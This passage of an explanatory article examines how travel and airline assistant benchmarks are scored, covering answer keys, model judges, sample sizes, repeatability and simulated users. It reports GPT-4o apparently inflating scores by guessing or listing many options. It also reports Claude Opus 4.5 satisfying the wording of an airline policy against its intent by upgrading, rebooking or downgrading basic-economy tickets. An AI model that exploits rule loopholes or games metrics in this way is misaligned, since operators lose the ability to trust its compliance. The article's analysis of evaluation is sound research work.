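| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

So an assistant could match GPT-4o's score of 0.710 without asking the traveller anything, by naming five plausible options or seven of any kind. Qian and colleagues similarly suggest, based on the low share of revealed wishes, that higher scores in this setting come more often from guessing or covering many options.

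However, GPT-4o was probably not guessing entirely at random. Its answers included the best option for 65% of the parts, while seven random picks would include it 39% of the time. It may have favoured cheap options, since the search results show prices and the best option is the cheapest correct one. It may also have named nearly every option for some parts of the trip and few for others. The reported averages don't show which of these it did, but neither would require information about what the traveller wanted.

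When assistants get only one choice, price may also help explain why Claude 4 Sonnet seems to have gained so little from its questions. It found the best option for 26.0% of the parts, compared with 20.4% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored higher overall because it more often chose a costlier correct option, which scores almost as high as the best one. If only the best option counted, Claude 4 Sonnet would rank first, and asking more questions would look more useful.

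Qian and colleagues also removed some of the unsuitable options from a smaller set of tasks, a change that would raise the score for random picking by about 0.06. DeepSeek-V3's score rose by 0.048, close to that figure, which is further evidence that it chose with little regard for the traveller's wishes. GPT-4o's score rose by only 0.004, presumably because it already ignored the unsuitable options.

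These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones appear to use what they learn much better. In Deng and colleagues' later experiment, the choices assistants recorded after their first reply were rarely wrong. Waiting for the traveller's answers therefore seems worthwhile for a current assistant, at least when the traveller is a language model that answers clearly and has only a few wishes to reveal.

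## How the finished trip is scored

Whether an assistant passes a task depends on the scoring rule as well as on the trip. In the Seattle example, three rules that current tests use would judge five of the nine possible trips as follows, assuming nothing else is wrong with them:

| Trip | Constraints broken | End-state check | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with H1, $790 | None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
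| F1 with H3, $835 | None | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| F3 with H1, $850 | None | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| F1 with H2, $700 | No free cancellation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| F2 with H2, $630 | Late arrival, no free cancellation | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Of the nine trips, the end-state check accepts only the stored answer, F1 with H1. The strict rule accepts the three that meet every constraint, and the loose rule accepts the eight that break at most one. An assistant that always booked F3 with H1 would make the traveller overpay by $60. It would score 0% on this task under the end-state check and 100% under the other two rules.

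If she cares only about price, the end-state check should reject that trip. Rejecting F1 with H3 is harder to defend, because the assistant would fail even if she looked at the nicer hotel, was happy to pay the extra $45 and confirmed the booking.

### The airline tasks in τ-bench

Yao and colleagues invented an airline with 300 flights between 20 US cities, 500 customers and 2,000 reservations. In each of the 50 tasks, a simulated customer wants to book, change or cancel a trip, or get a refund. The assistant has 13 tools, six of which change something, such as a reservation's flights, passengers or bags. The other seven look up information, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a human.

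The assistant also receives the airline's policy, which runs to about two pages. A reservation can have at most five passengers, and the customer can pay with at most one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards. Anyone can cancel within 24 hours of booking. After that, unless the airline has cancelled the flight, economy passengers need insurance that covers their reason. The assistant may offer compensation for a delay only if the customer complains and asks for it. The number of free checked bags depends on membership and cabin:

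| Membership | Basic economy | Economy | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Silver | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gold | 2 | 3 | 3 |

A silver member who flies economy with three bags gets two free and should pay $50 for the third. The booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the assistant enters, so an assistant that reads the wrong row of the baggage table and charges for two gets no error message. It fails the task when the final database doesn't match the stored one.

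The score for a conversation is

r = r_action × r_output

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the stored correct version, and the second is 1 if the assistant's messages contain every piece of information on a list, such as a refund amount. Lookups don't affect the result, and neither does the order of the conversation. This works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome.

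A program can apply this method quickly and get the same answer every time. The score also doesn't depend on how the assistant communicates. Sierra reused the tasks and the scorer for assistants that talk to customers by phone, the best of which reached 67% in April 2026.

The airline score depends in large part on following the airline's rules, so it measures something narrower than skill at arranging trips. When Yao and colleagues removed those rules from the prompt, GPT-4o's score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The rules also forbid subjective recommendations, so the assistant isn't supposed to tell a traveller which of two flights is better.

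### What the end-state check misses

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a correct database is necessary but may not be sufficient. The policy requires the assistant to list a booking's details and get a clear yes before making it. An assistant that booked F1 with H1 without asking the Seattle traveller would still pass, because the database would be correct.

*τ²-Bench: Airline* (OpenRouter, 2026) gives examples from test runs by OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to models from many providers and uses the airline tasks to find out which providers run a model well. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a basic-economy ticket that is more than 24 hours old and has no insurance. The correct response is to refuse, which leaves the stored database unchanged. GPT-4o-mini looked up the reservation, explained the rule and passed. An assistant that ignored the customer's question, or immediately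 transferred every caller to a human, would also have passed. An assistant that breaks the rule does fail, as the same model did in another run when it cancelled the ticket and promised a $208 refund.

The check on information is equally literal. One customer wants to move five business-class reservations to economy and to know how much this saves. The assistant's messages must contain "23553", so an assistant that gives the exact amount of $23,552.50 fails. When GPT-4o-mini attempted this task, it changed all five reservations correctly but told the customer she had saved $14,965. It scored zero, the same as an assistant that had done nothing. A fail is reasonable because the customer received badly wrong information, but the score doesn't show that most of the work was right.

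### Newer versions and the latest scores

In 2024, GPT-4o had the best airline score, 35.2%. In June 2025, Sierra released τ²-bench, which added technical support tasks in which the assistant guides a customer through repairs. In March 2026, it released τ³-bench, which corrected many of the older tasks, including airline ones, with fixes from Amazon and Anthropic. τ³-bench also added tests of voice calls and of searching a bank's internal documents. Sierra puts the best text assistants at about 85%, but that figure isn't for the airline tasks alone.

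GPT-5.1 ranks first on the airline tasks, with 80.0%, in OpenRouter's results as of 3 December 2026. The top 28 entries all score between 76% and 80%, a spread equivalent to two tasks out of 50, and many of their scores vary by two or three points from run to run. GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. Its first place is therefore better evidence that the test no longer separates the leading models than that GPT-5.1 is the best airline assistant.

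These percentages also depend on which model plays the customer. OpenRouter uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and warns that a different model would shift the scores. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.1 when it tested its own models, and added instructions to help the assistant avoid known mistakes. Equally good assistants could therefore score 80% in one company's tests and 88% in the other's.

### The basic-economy ticket

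One airline task led to a disagreement about what a correct answer is. A distressed customer wants to move a basic-economy flight by two days, and the stored answer is to refuse, because the policy says that basic-economy flights cannot be modified. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the announcement of that model in November 2025, describes how the model found another way:

1. The policy lets every passenger change cabin, including those in basic economy, so the assistant can upgrade the ticket to economy.
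2. The ticket is then no longer basic economy, so the assistant can change the flight.

The customer pays the difference in fare and travels on the day he wants. The test counted this as a failure.

The announcement calls the solution "insightful (and legitimate)", and there is a good case for this. Both steps follow the written rules, and the customer pays for the more flexible ticket. In a January 2026 article, Anthropic likewise says the model found a better solution for the user. The introductory example in the original τ-bench paper offers some support as well. A customer wants to change a basic-economy flight she booked less than a day earlier. The assistant says this is impossible but offers to cancel the ticket and book a new one, and Yao and colleagues present this as the right response. So at least in that case, they did not think the airline wanted to prevent every way of switching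 flights.

The model's system card, a longer technical report from Anthropic, is more critical. It says the policy was designed to prevent this outcome, and that the model followed the wording of its instructions but not their intent. It also reports two variations that are harder to defend. In some runs, the model cancelled a ticket and booked a new one, reasoning that this wasn't a modification. In others, it considered moving the passenger back to basic economy after changing the flight. If the airline then refunds the fare difference, the customer has changed a cheap, inflexible ticket for almost nothing, and the rule against changes has no effect.

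An airline might accept the upgrade but object to the downgrade afterwards. The end-state check can't reflect this because it has one stored answer and rejects everything else. It also gives the same score to an assistant that ignored the policy and one that read it more closely than the people who wrote the task. Anthropic found that the behaviour disappeared when the policy included an explicit statement that it was meant to prevent any path to a modification. This suggests that the unclear policy was a bigger problem than any unwillingness to follow it. A company using such an assistant would still want to know that it looks for gaps in the rules, which is hard to learn from a score of zero.

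Anthropic corrected the loopholes and other errors in the airline tasks and tested three models on both versions:

| Assistant | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

The first two models scored almost the same on the original tasks but ten points apart on the corrected ones. The loopholes explain only part of this change, because the corrections also fixed other faults. Anthropic had an interest in corrections that favoured its newest model, although Sierra later adopted several of the fixes. Anthropic recommends against using the original airline tasks to compare models or to measure how reliably they follow a policy.

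### Strict and loose rules

A test that accepts any suitable trip avoids the problem of the single stored answer. Shen and colleagues count three kinds of fault in a TRIP-Bench itinerary: F_feas for basic feasibility, F_sound for sound planning, and F_user for the traveller's own constraints. There are four feasibility checks and eight planning checks, while the number of user constraints varies from task to task. An itinerary passes if

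strict rule: F_feas = 0, F_sound = 0 and F_user = 0

loose rule: F_feas = 0, F_sound ≤ 2 and F_user ≤ 1

Under the strict rule, most models passed less than 10% of the tasks. When a test is this hard, a loose rule can still distinguish an assistant that nearly succeeds from one that fails completely. For example, GLM-4.7 without reasoning passed 34% of the easy tasks under the loose rule and none under the strict one.

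The choice of rule can also change which model looks better. On the easy tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than GPT-5.2 under the loose rule but worse under the strict one, because its plans more often had a few faults and less often had none. A traveller who intends to check and adjust the plan herself might be happy with either model, but the strict score matters much more if the assistant is going to book the trip.

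The loose rule forgives one broken constraint however many there are. An easy task can have as few as two user constraints, in which case an assistant can pass after ignoring half of what the traveller asked for. A hard task can have 14, and the assistant must then satisfy at least 13. Suppose an assistant meets each constraint with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, and makes no other mistakes. Its chance of passing would be:

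| User constraints | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 95% |
| 14 | 23% | 58% |

The assistant's scores would fall steeply from easy to hard tasks under both scoring rules, even if it handled each constraint just as well in the hard tasks.

The loose rule also treats all of the traveller's constraints as equally important. In the Seattle example, it would accept F1 with H2, a hotel booking that can't be cancelled, F2 with H1, even though the flight arrives more than two hours late, and F3 with H3, which is $35 over budget. The traveller might agree to one of these if the assistant told her about the problem. If it didn't, she might only discover that her hotel isn't refundable when she tries to cancel it. Neither rule takes into account whether the assistant told her.

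### A model judge with two corrections

Many requests to a travel assistant, such as one for a pleasant restaurant on the way to the station, have no stored answer or list of constraints, so a program can't easily check the reply. Cheng and colleagues therefore use a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to grade the conversations in TravelBench.

The judge gives a score from 1 to 5 on each of several criteria. Three apply to every solvable task: whether the assistant understood the goal and planned its tool calls well, whether it reported the tools' replies accurately, and whether the answer is clear and helpful. In multi-turn tasks, the judge also rates whether the assistant asked useful questions without burdening the user. If r̄ is the average of these ratings, the score for the task is

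S = (r̄ − 1)/4 × m/5 × (1 − e/n)

The first factor converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. In the second, m is another score from 1 to 5, which the same model gives when it checks whether the original grade was reasonable. In the third, e is the number of tool calls with an invalid format and n is the total number of calls.

Suppose the assistant in the Seattle example proposes F3 with H1, and the judge gives it one 5 and three 4s. The average is 4.25, which converts to 0.81. If the second check finds nothing wrong, m is 5 and the score stays the same. If one of the ten tool calls lacks a date, the final score falls to 0.73. The $60 the traveller overpays lowers the score only if the judge identifies a cheaper trip in the search results.

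The penalty for tool errors can be large. MiniMax-M2 had the second-highest rating of 15 models in the multi-turn tasks, at 78.4 out of 100, but 15% of its calls were invalid. The penalty cut its score to 66.8 and moved it down to fourth place. Cheng and colleagues argue that the lower score better reflects its practical usefulness. A high error rate wastes time and money, but a traveller never sees a failed call that the assistant repeats correctly a second later. The penalty also depends on the share of invalid calls, so one error in two calls halves the score, while one in 20 lowers it by only 5%. An assistant could reduce its penalty by making unnecessary searches, although the judge is supposed to deduct points for those.

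How Cheng and colleagues combine the results matters even more for the ranking. The 100 unsolvable tasks count for as much of the overall score as either set of 500 solvable ones:

| Assistant | Multi-turn | Single-turn | Unsolvable | Overall | Overall if every task counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 62.6 | 82.6 | 83.7 | 76.3 | 73.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 51.3 | 72.5 | 80.2 |

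Qwen-Plus has the best overall score in the benchmark, but DeepSeek-V3.2 scores 20 points higher in conversations where the assistant has to ask questions. A company whose users often make impossible requests might still prefer Qwen-Plus. For most other companies, the separate scores are more informative than the overall score.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the judge with human annotators. In the multi-turn tasks, its ratings differed from theirs by 0.52 points on average, while the annotators differed from each other by 0.48. This is good evidence that the judge is about as reliable as one more human grader. For a single rating, a 0.52-point difference on a five-point scale is still equivalent to 13 points out of 100. Random errors would mostly cancel out in an average over 500 tasks, but a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, would remain.

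Two other checks provide only limited evidence that the judge is accurate. The judge gave nearly identical overall scores when it graded the same conversations three times, but its settings minimise randomness, so it would also repeat its mistakes. The second check, done by the same model, lowered the score in 3.3% of 1,500 sampled conversations, mostly for invented information that the judge had missed the first time. These corrections seem justified, but the model may miss the same errors twice.

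### Trip+ and the tired traveller

Trip+ scores an assistant's work in several layers. Chen and colleagues use rules wherever a program can check the answer, and model judges only for the rest.

First, a program checks whether the assistant gave the right kind of response: a plan, a question or a statement that no solution exists. Suppose the Seattle traveller lowers her budget to $700, which makes the trip impossible. The assistant should ask which constraint she would relax, unless she has made clear that she doesn't want questions, in which case it should say that nothing fits. This rule is sensible for a person who wants help, but it means the assistant can be marked wrong for correctly saying that nothing fits.

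If the assistant was supposed to produce a plan and did, the program checks that the itinerary is complete, that its places and connections are real, and that its times and costs are workable. The feasibility score is the average of the pass rates in these three areas. The program then calculates the share of hard constraints that the plan meets. F1 with H2 would score 2/3 on the Seattle traveller's three constraints, whereas a rule that required all three would give it 0.

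Each preference scores 1, 0.5 or 0 points, according to fixed limits. For a traveller who likes a relaxed pace, a day with up to three attractions scores 1, a day with four scores 0.5, and a day with five or more scores 0. In conversations with several requests, two more scores measure how much of the latest request the assistant fulfilled and how many earlier requirements it preserved.

Finally, four small language models play the traveller and rate each activity from 1 to 5 for physical effort, weather and crowds, timing, spending, and how well it matches the traveller's interests. For physical effort, 5 means easy movement with plenty of rest, 3 is acceptable but visibly tiring, and 1 is a severe burden. The average is converted to a scale from 0 to 1, as in TravelBench, and the median of the four judges is used as the score.

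These are the results for five of the 18 models, out of 100:

| Assistant | Right kind of response | Feasibility | Hard constraints | Preferences | Simulated traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.4 | 88.1 | 90.5 | 63.9 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 76.7 | 81.1 | 58.5 | 51.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.4 | 74.3 | 76.3 | 57.3 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 33.7 | 69.4 | 72.4 | 63.2 | 50.5 |
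| Qwen3.6-35B | 69.1 | 42.9 | 45.9 | 58.4 | 51.4 |

The layers are useful because they show different weaknesses. Qwen3.5-122B gave the right kind of response in only a third of the turns, but its plans were nearly as feasible as Gemma's. The feasibility score covers only turns where the assistant correctly chose to make a plan, so on its own it would have hidden how often Qwen gave the wrong kind of response. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best planner, had trouble with long conversations. When an ambiguous request came in the third turn of the longest type of conversation, it fulfilled only 41% of what was newly requested.

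Chen and colleagues conclude that the models favour feasible but exhausting trips. The rule-based scores partly support this. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored at least 95 for dates, hotels, group size and budget, but only 39 for comfort and pace. The days it planned were often longer and fuller than the limits for the traveller allowed. The benchmark's builders chose these limits themselves, but they state them explicitly, so a reader who thinks four attractions a day is fine can see what difference that would make.

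The simulated traveller's ratings are weaker evidence. All 18 models scored between 47.6 and 51.8, which corresponds to an average rating between 2.9 and 3.1, while their feasibility scores ranged from 42.9 to 88.1. Qwen3.6-35B failed more than half of the feasibility checks, yet the simulated traveller rated its trips slightly higher than Gemini's. Perhaps all these models produce equally tiring trips, but it seems at least as likely that the judges rate almost any itinerary near 3. The judges also found fatigue in 97% of Gemini's valid plans, and a problem that appears in nearly every plan can't help anyone choose between them. Ratings of trips planned by good human travel agents would help to settle the question. If those trips also scored about 50, the models' scores would be little evidence of poor planning.

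Chen and colleagues tested the judges in three ways. They compared how each pair of judges ranked the 18 models, and the average correlation was 0.65, where 1 means identical rankings. This is moderate agreement, and respectable given how close together the scores are. They also calculated Cronbach's α, a standard measure of consistency between raters:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the judges' variances / variance of their summed scores)

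Here k is the number of judges, and the variances are taken across the 18 models. If the judges' scores rise and fall together, the variance of the sum is large and α is close to 1. α was 0.83, which is usually considered good. But it would be the same if all four judges took half a point off every trip, because none of the variances would change. So α shows that the judges agree with each other, but not that a traveller would agree with them.

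In the third test, people reviewed 1,825 activities from 50 itineraries and found 93% of the judges' ratings consistent with their stated reasons, the itinerary and the scoring guide. In one of the exceptions, a judge had marked an activity down to 2 for starting early, though it began at 09:02. The reviewers saw each rating before deciding whether it was defensible, which is an easier standard to meet than matching a rating they had given independently. They hadn't taken the trips either. Chen and colleagues accept that a language model can't capture real physical or emotional experience, and call testing with people a crucial next step.

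Rating the experience is still worthwhile, because the other methods leave it out. F3 with H1 costs the Seattle traveller $60 more than the cheapest suitable trip, but it gets her there at 13:00 instead of 16:30. She might gladly pay that for an afternoon in the city, even though she asked for the lowest price.

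## Wrong answer keys, small samples and unstable scores

Like Anthropic, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) found faults in the τ-bench airline tasks. HAL, a Princeton project that runs many models on the same benchmarks and publishes the results, now treats 24 of the 50 original tasks as faulty and bases its main results on the other 26.

### The audit of the airline tasks

HAL took this list from an audit by Amazon researchers, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers checked every task while developing a safeguard that makes an assistant ask for confirmation before it changes anything, described in *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025). HAL's page on the cleaned tasks names four kinds of fault. The first three examples below come from the audit. The last is invented because HAL gives no example.

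| Fault | Stored answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong passenger details | Separate tickets for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson | The customer asked for Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson |
| Breaks the policy | A $150 certificate for a delayed flight | The policy requires the customer to change or cancel the booking first, and this customer wants neither |
| Ambiguous request | One pair of flights as the "second-cheapest" option | Another pair fits the request equally well |
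| Past date | A booking for 10 May, when the airline's calendar stands at 15 May | No assistant can make the booking |

An assistant that correctly handles the first two requests fails both tasks. With the ambiguous request, it passes or fails depending on which flights it happens to pick.

Some of the corrections are debatable. One adds alternative orders for changing a flight, a passenger and some bags, although the end-state check compares only the final database, which should be the same in any order. In another task, a customer says that somebody approved a cancellation by phone. The correction changes the expected outcome from keeping the booking to cancelling it, which rewards an assistant for believing the customer. In a third task, a customer has two flights on the same day and wants to cancel one. Cuadron and colleagues removed the cancellation from the answer because the assistant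 should first ask which flight to cancel. But under the new answer as printed, an assistant that asked and then cancelled the right flight would fail.

HAL avoids these problems by dropping the 24 tasks instead of adopting new answers. The remaining 26 may still have flaws, because Cuadron and colleagues also found that 31 of the 50 requests lacked necessary detail, and at least seven of those 31 must be among the 26.

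Cuadron and colleagues released their own corrected set, τ-Bench Verified, which keeps all 50 tasks and adds detail to the requests. Sierra says the Amazon fixes in τ³-bench come from a related audit, τ²-Bench Verified.

### What happens to the scores

HAL lists 13 assistants for the cleaned tasks and 13 for the original set:

| Success rate | Original 50 tasks | Cleaned 26 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 21.3% | 32.1% |
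| Median | 47.2% | 65.4% |
| Average | 44.4% | 62.0% |
| Highest | 58.8% | 83.1% |

If both lists cover the same assistants and runs, the average success rate on the 24 discarded tasks was about 25%. Some of those tasks may have been hard as well as faulty, so the faults may not explain the whole rise from 44% to 62%. The gap between the best and worst assistants also grew, from 37.5 points to 51, which makes the assistants easier to tell apart.

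Cuadron and colleagues tested three models on the original tasks and on their corrected version, running each set three times:

| Assistant | Original | τ-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 went from last place to first. The added detail probably made some requests easier, but that should have helped all three models. A faulty answer key can therefore change which assistant ranks first, as well as lower all their scores.

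Even with a correct answer key, an assistant that does nothing can pass many of the tasks that call for a refusal. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that a program that ends every conversation immediately scores 38% on the original airline tasks, higher than GPT-4o's 35.2%, the top score in 2024. Cuadron and colleagues' corrections remove the required change from four tasks and add a required change to four others, so the score for doing nothing should stay about the same.

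### Leaked tasks and ungraded conversations

On 8 December 2025, HAL withdrew a group of airline results produced with a scaffold called Few Shot. A scaffold is the program that supplies a model with its prompts and tools, and Few Shot showed the model worked examples before it started. According to the notice on HAL's *TAU-bench Airline* page, the file of examples contained tasks from the test itself.

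Only some of the withdrawn scores were high. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recovered them from HAL's archives for the 41 tasks whose stored solution reads or changes the database. Of the nine models that also ran with an ordinary scaffold, Tool-Calling, five did better with Few Shot and four did worse. GPT-4.1 scored 51% with Few Shot and 29% with Tool-Calling, while DeepSeek V3 scored 22% and 38%. The scaffolds differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the leak helped. HAL was right to remove the results, because nobody could tell which successes came from skill rather than the leak.

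Liu also found that HAL had recorded some conversations as failures without grading them, an error unrelated to the tasks or the models. HAL had tested the same nine models with a third, general-purpose scaffold called Generalist, which scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. The scorer runs only when a conversation formally ends, usually because the simulated user sends a stop signal or the assistant transfers the customer to a human. Generalist often sent a closing message and exited before either happened, so the scorer did not check the database and HAL recorded a failure. The scorer graded only 51% of Generalist's conversations, compared with 98% of Tool-Calling's.

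When Liu graded the rest under the benchmark's own rule, the 13-point gap disappeared. With Generalist, o4-mini's score rose from 18% to 38%, close to its 41% with Tool-Calling. However, most of the overall gain came from tasks where the database should stay unchanged, which an assistant can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that required a change, Generalist improved only from 28% to 33%. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning to the leaderboard in October 2026, but left the scores as they were.

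Even a correct scorer can produce different results when a benchmark's criteria change. Release 1.0.0 of τ²-bench changed the criteria for 14 of the 50 airline tasks. Liu applied the new criteria to 800 saved conversations, and 77 results flipped, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. The models' scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking.

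### How much 50 tasks can show

Suppose the answers and the scorer are now perfect, and an assistant passes 30 of 50 tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of similar requests, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the success rate and n is the number of tasks. At a success rate of 60%, the margin depends on n as follows:

| Number of tasks | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| 26, as in HAL's cleaned set | ±19 points |
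| 50, as in the original airline set | ±14 points |
| 281, as in COMPASS | ±6 points |
| 500, as in each large TravelBench set | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

The assistant's success rate on airline requests of this kind could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. Removing the faulty tasks makes the score more accurate on average but less precise. The formula also somewhat understates the uncertainty, because it assumes the tasks were drawn at random from real requests, when the benchmarks' builders wrote or selected them.

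Each entry on HAL's airline leaderboard comes from a single run, and the top 13 scores range from 56% to 44%. This is a difference of six tasks, so the order within that group means little.

If the builders publish the outcome of every task, comparing two assistants task by task gives a more precise result than comparing their total scores. Suppose one assistant passes 32 of 50 tasks and another passes 28. Treated as separate samples, the 8-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points. But if the two disagree on only ten tasks, and the first passes seven of those while the second passes three, the margin falls to about 12 points, which is still too wide to show that the first assistant is better.

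Running every task several times reduces the margin of error only modestly, because some tasks are easier than others and repeating a task doesn't show how the assistant would do on a new one. HAL's best assistant on the cleaned tasks passed 83.1% of 130 runs, five for each task. The margin would be about 6 points if these were 130 different tasks. Using HAL's figure for how much the results varied within tasks, the margin is about 11 points, compared with about 14 if each task were run once.

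Small groups can also make chance look like a property of the model. Qin and colleagues compared how each assistant did with the nine styles of simulated traveller in COMPASS. They divided the standard deviation of the nine success rates by their average, which gave 13% for GPT-5 and 43% for Qwen3-8B, and concluded that GPT-5 was the most consistent across styles. But each style has only about 31 conversations. Even if style had no effect, an assistant with a success rate of p would have an expected figure of about

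√((1 − p)/(31p))

This is 16% for an assistant that succeeds 55% of the time, roughly GPT-5's level, and 36% for one that succeeds 20% of the time. A weaker assistant would therefore look less consistent even if style had no effect on its performance. The figures are poor evidence that style affects some models more than others.

### Succeeding every time

An average also hides whether an assistant can repeat a success. Yao and colleagues' pass^k measures this as the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an assistant attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

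C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The denominator is the number of possible sets of k runs, and the numerator is the number of those sets that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs, for example, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.6. Only one of the five possible sets of four runs does, so pass^4 is 0.2.

If an assistant has an 80% chance of success on every task and its attempts are independent, its chance of four successes in a row is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. But many assistants could average 80% without having the same chance on every task:

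| Chance of success on each task | pass^1 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on all of them | 80% | 41% |
| 100% on half and 60% on the other half | 80% | 56% |
| 100% on four fifths and 0% on one fifth | 80% | 80% |

The more the tasks differ in difficulty for an assistant, the more slowly its pass^k falls as k increases. Raising the average score to the fourth power therefore underestimates pass^4 unless all tasks are equally hard.

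Actual results are far from the equal case. Yao and colleagues later published airline results for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured pass^k | 46.0% | 32.6% | 26.3% | 22.5% |
| If every task had a 46% chance | 46.0% | 21.2% | 9.7% | 4.5% |

The model must have passed some tasks nearly every time and failed others nearly every time. A company can manage this pattern more easily than random failures, because it can learn which requests to pass to a human. A traveller whose request is one the model nearly always fails is unlikely to succeed by trying again.

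However, a high pass^k does not guarantee that an assistant is useful. The program that does nothing scores 38% for every value of k, so its pass^4 is well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

Rabanser and colleagues use a different measure, which counts consistent failure as well as consistent success. If p̂ is the share of a task's five runs that succeed, the task scores (2p̂ − 1)². This is 1 when every run has the same result and falls to 0.04 when the runs split three to two. On the cleaned airline tasks, the 13 assistants average between 0.31 and 0.77. An assistant that passes 32.1% of its runs scores 0.69, higher than the 0.50 scored by one that passes 78.5%. Runs of the same task differ even though Rabanser and colleagues turned off random word choice wherever the model allowed it. They attribute the remaining variation to technical causes, such as rounding differences when a server handles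 several requests at once.

### Repeating the whole test

Qin and colleagues ran COMPASS five times with Claude Sonnet 4. The share of tasks with a proposal in the top 5% ranged from 31.9% to 35.0%, with an average of 33.7% and a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage points. The share for the top 20% varied more, from 47.4% to 55.0%.

A standard deviation of 1.0 is small compared with the variation of about 3 points expected if every task had the same 33.7% chance of success. Most tasks therefore probably had the same result in every run, though five runs are too few to measure this precisely. Because all five runs use the same tasks, the margin of error for drawing a different set of 281 tasks is still between 5 and 6 points.

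Qin and colleagues conclude that the test captures systematic differences between assistants instead of noise. This is reasonable for assistants that differ by much more than a point or two on these tasks. But GPT-5 played the traveller in every run, with the same rules for disclosing constraints and responding to proposals. If it states an arrival time more clearly than most people would, it probably does so in all five runs, and the assistant's score is too high by a similar amount each time. This would not increase the standard deviation, which doesn't measure how the score would change with another simulator or with people.

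## The same tasks with people in place of simulated users

Two studies had people play the customer in τ-bench, keeping the original tools and end-state check. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of the retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. About 350 people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria did four tasks each. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used all 165 tasks, airline and retail, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant. Its 451 participants lived in the US, and three different people did each task, which gave 495 conversations. The same assistant also did the tasks with 31 simulators.

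In one of the airline tasks, a participant has to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. She reads an instruction like the one a simulated user would receive, types messages in a chat window, and ends the conversation when she thinks the task is finished. She then fills in a survey about the assistant.

The results bear on three claims about tests with simulated users: that an assistant succeeds as often in them as it does with people, that the tests rank assistants correctly, and that a passed task means a satisfied customer. One of these claims could be true of a simulator even if the others are false.

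### One language model in place of another

Before turning to people, Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that plays the customer. GPT-4o remained the assistant and attempted all 115 retail tasks three times with each simulator:

| Model playing the customer | Average success | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 points |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 points |
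| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 points |

The difference between the two Claude models is 8.9 points, about three times its standard error, so it is probably not just chance. It is also more than twice the spread among the top 28 entries in OpenRouter's airline results.

Some of this variation may come from simulator errors. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, looked for errors by the simulated user that changed a task's result. With GLM-5.2 as the assistant, it found such errors in 23.9% of conversations when GLM-5.2 also played the user, and in 50.0% when Qwen3.5 did. The benchmark uses GLM-5.2 as its simulated user.

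### Success with people

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It scored higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The highest of 31 results probably owes something to luck, but a gap of 14 points is too large for luck alone. GPT-5.2 scored below 63.6% with all four models specially trained to imitate users or human-like behaviour. Zhou and colleagues attribute these lower scores to the simulators' trouble following complex instructions, not to greater realism.

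Seshadri and colleagues report a success rate of 45.2% with their US participants. This rate isn't comparable with the 67.0 to 75.9% in the table above, because the 18 tasks are harder on average than the full set. The researchers had run GPT-4o five times on every task, with GPT-4o also playing the customer, and then picked three tasks that succeeded in none of the runs, three that succeeded in one, and so on up to five. Simulated success on these 18 tasks therefore averages 50.0%, about 5 points higher than with the US participants.

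Both studies found that assistants did worse with people than with simulated users, but they tested different assistants on different tasks, so the gaps they found can't be used to correct other scores.

### Shorter messages and less politeness

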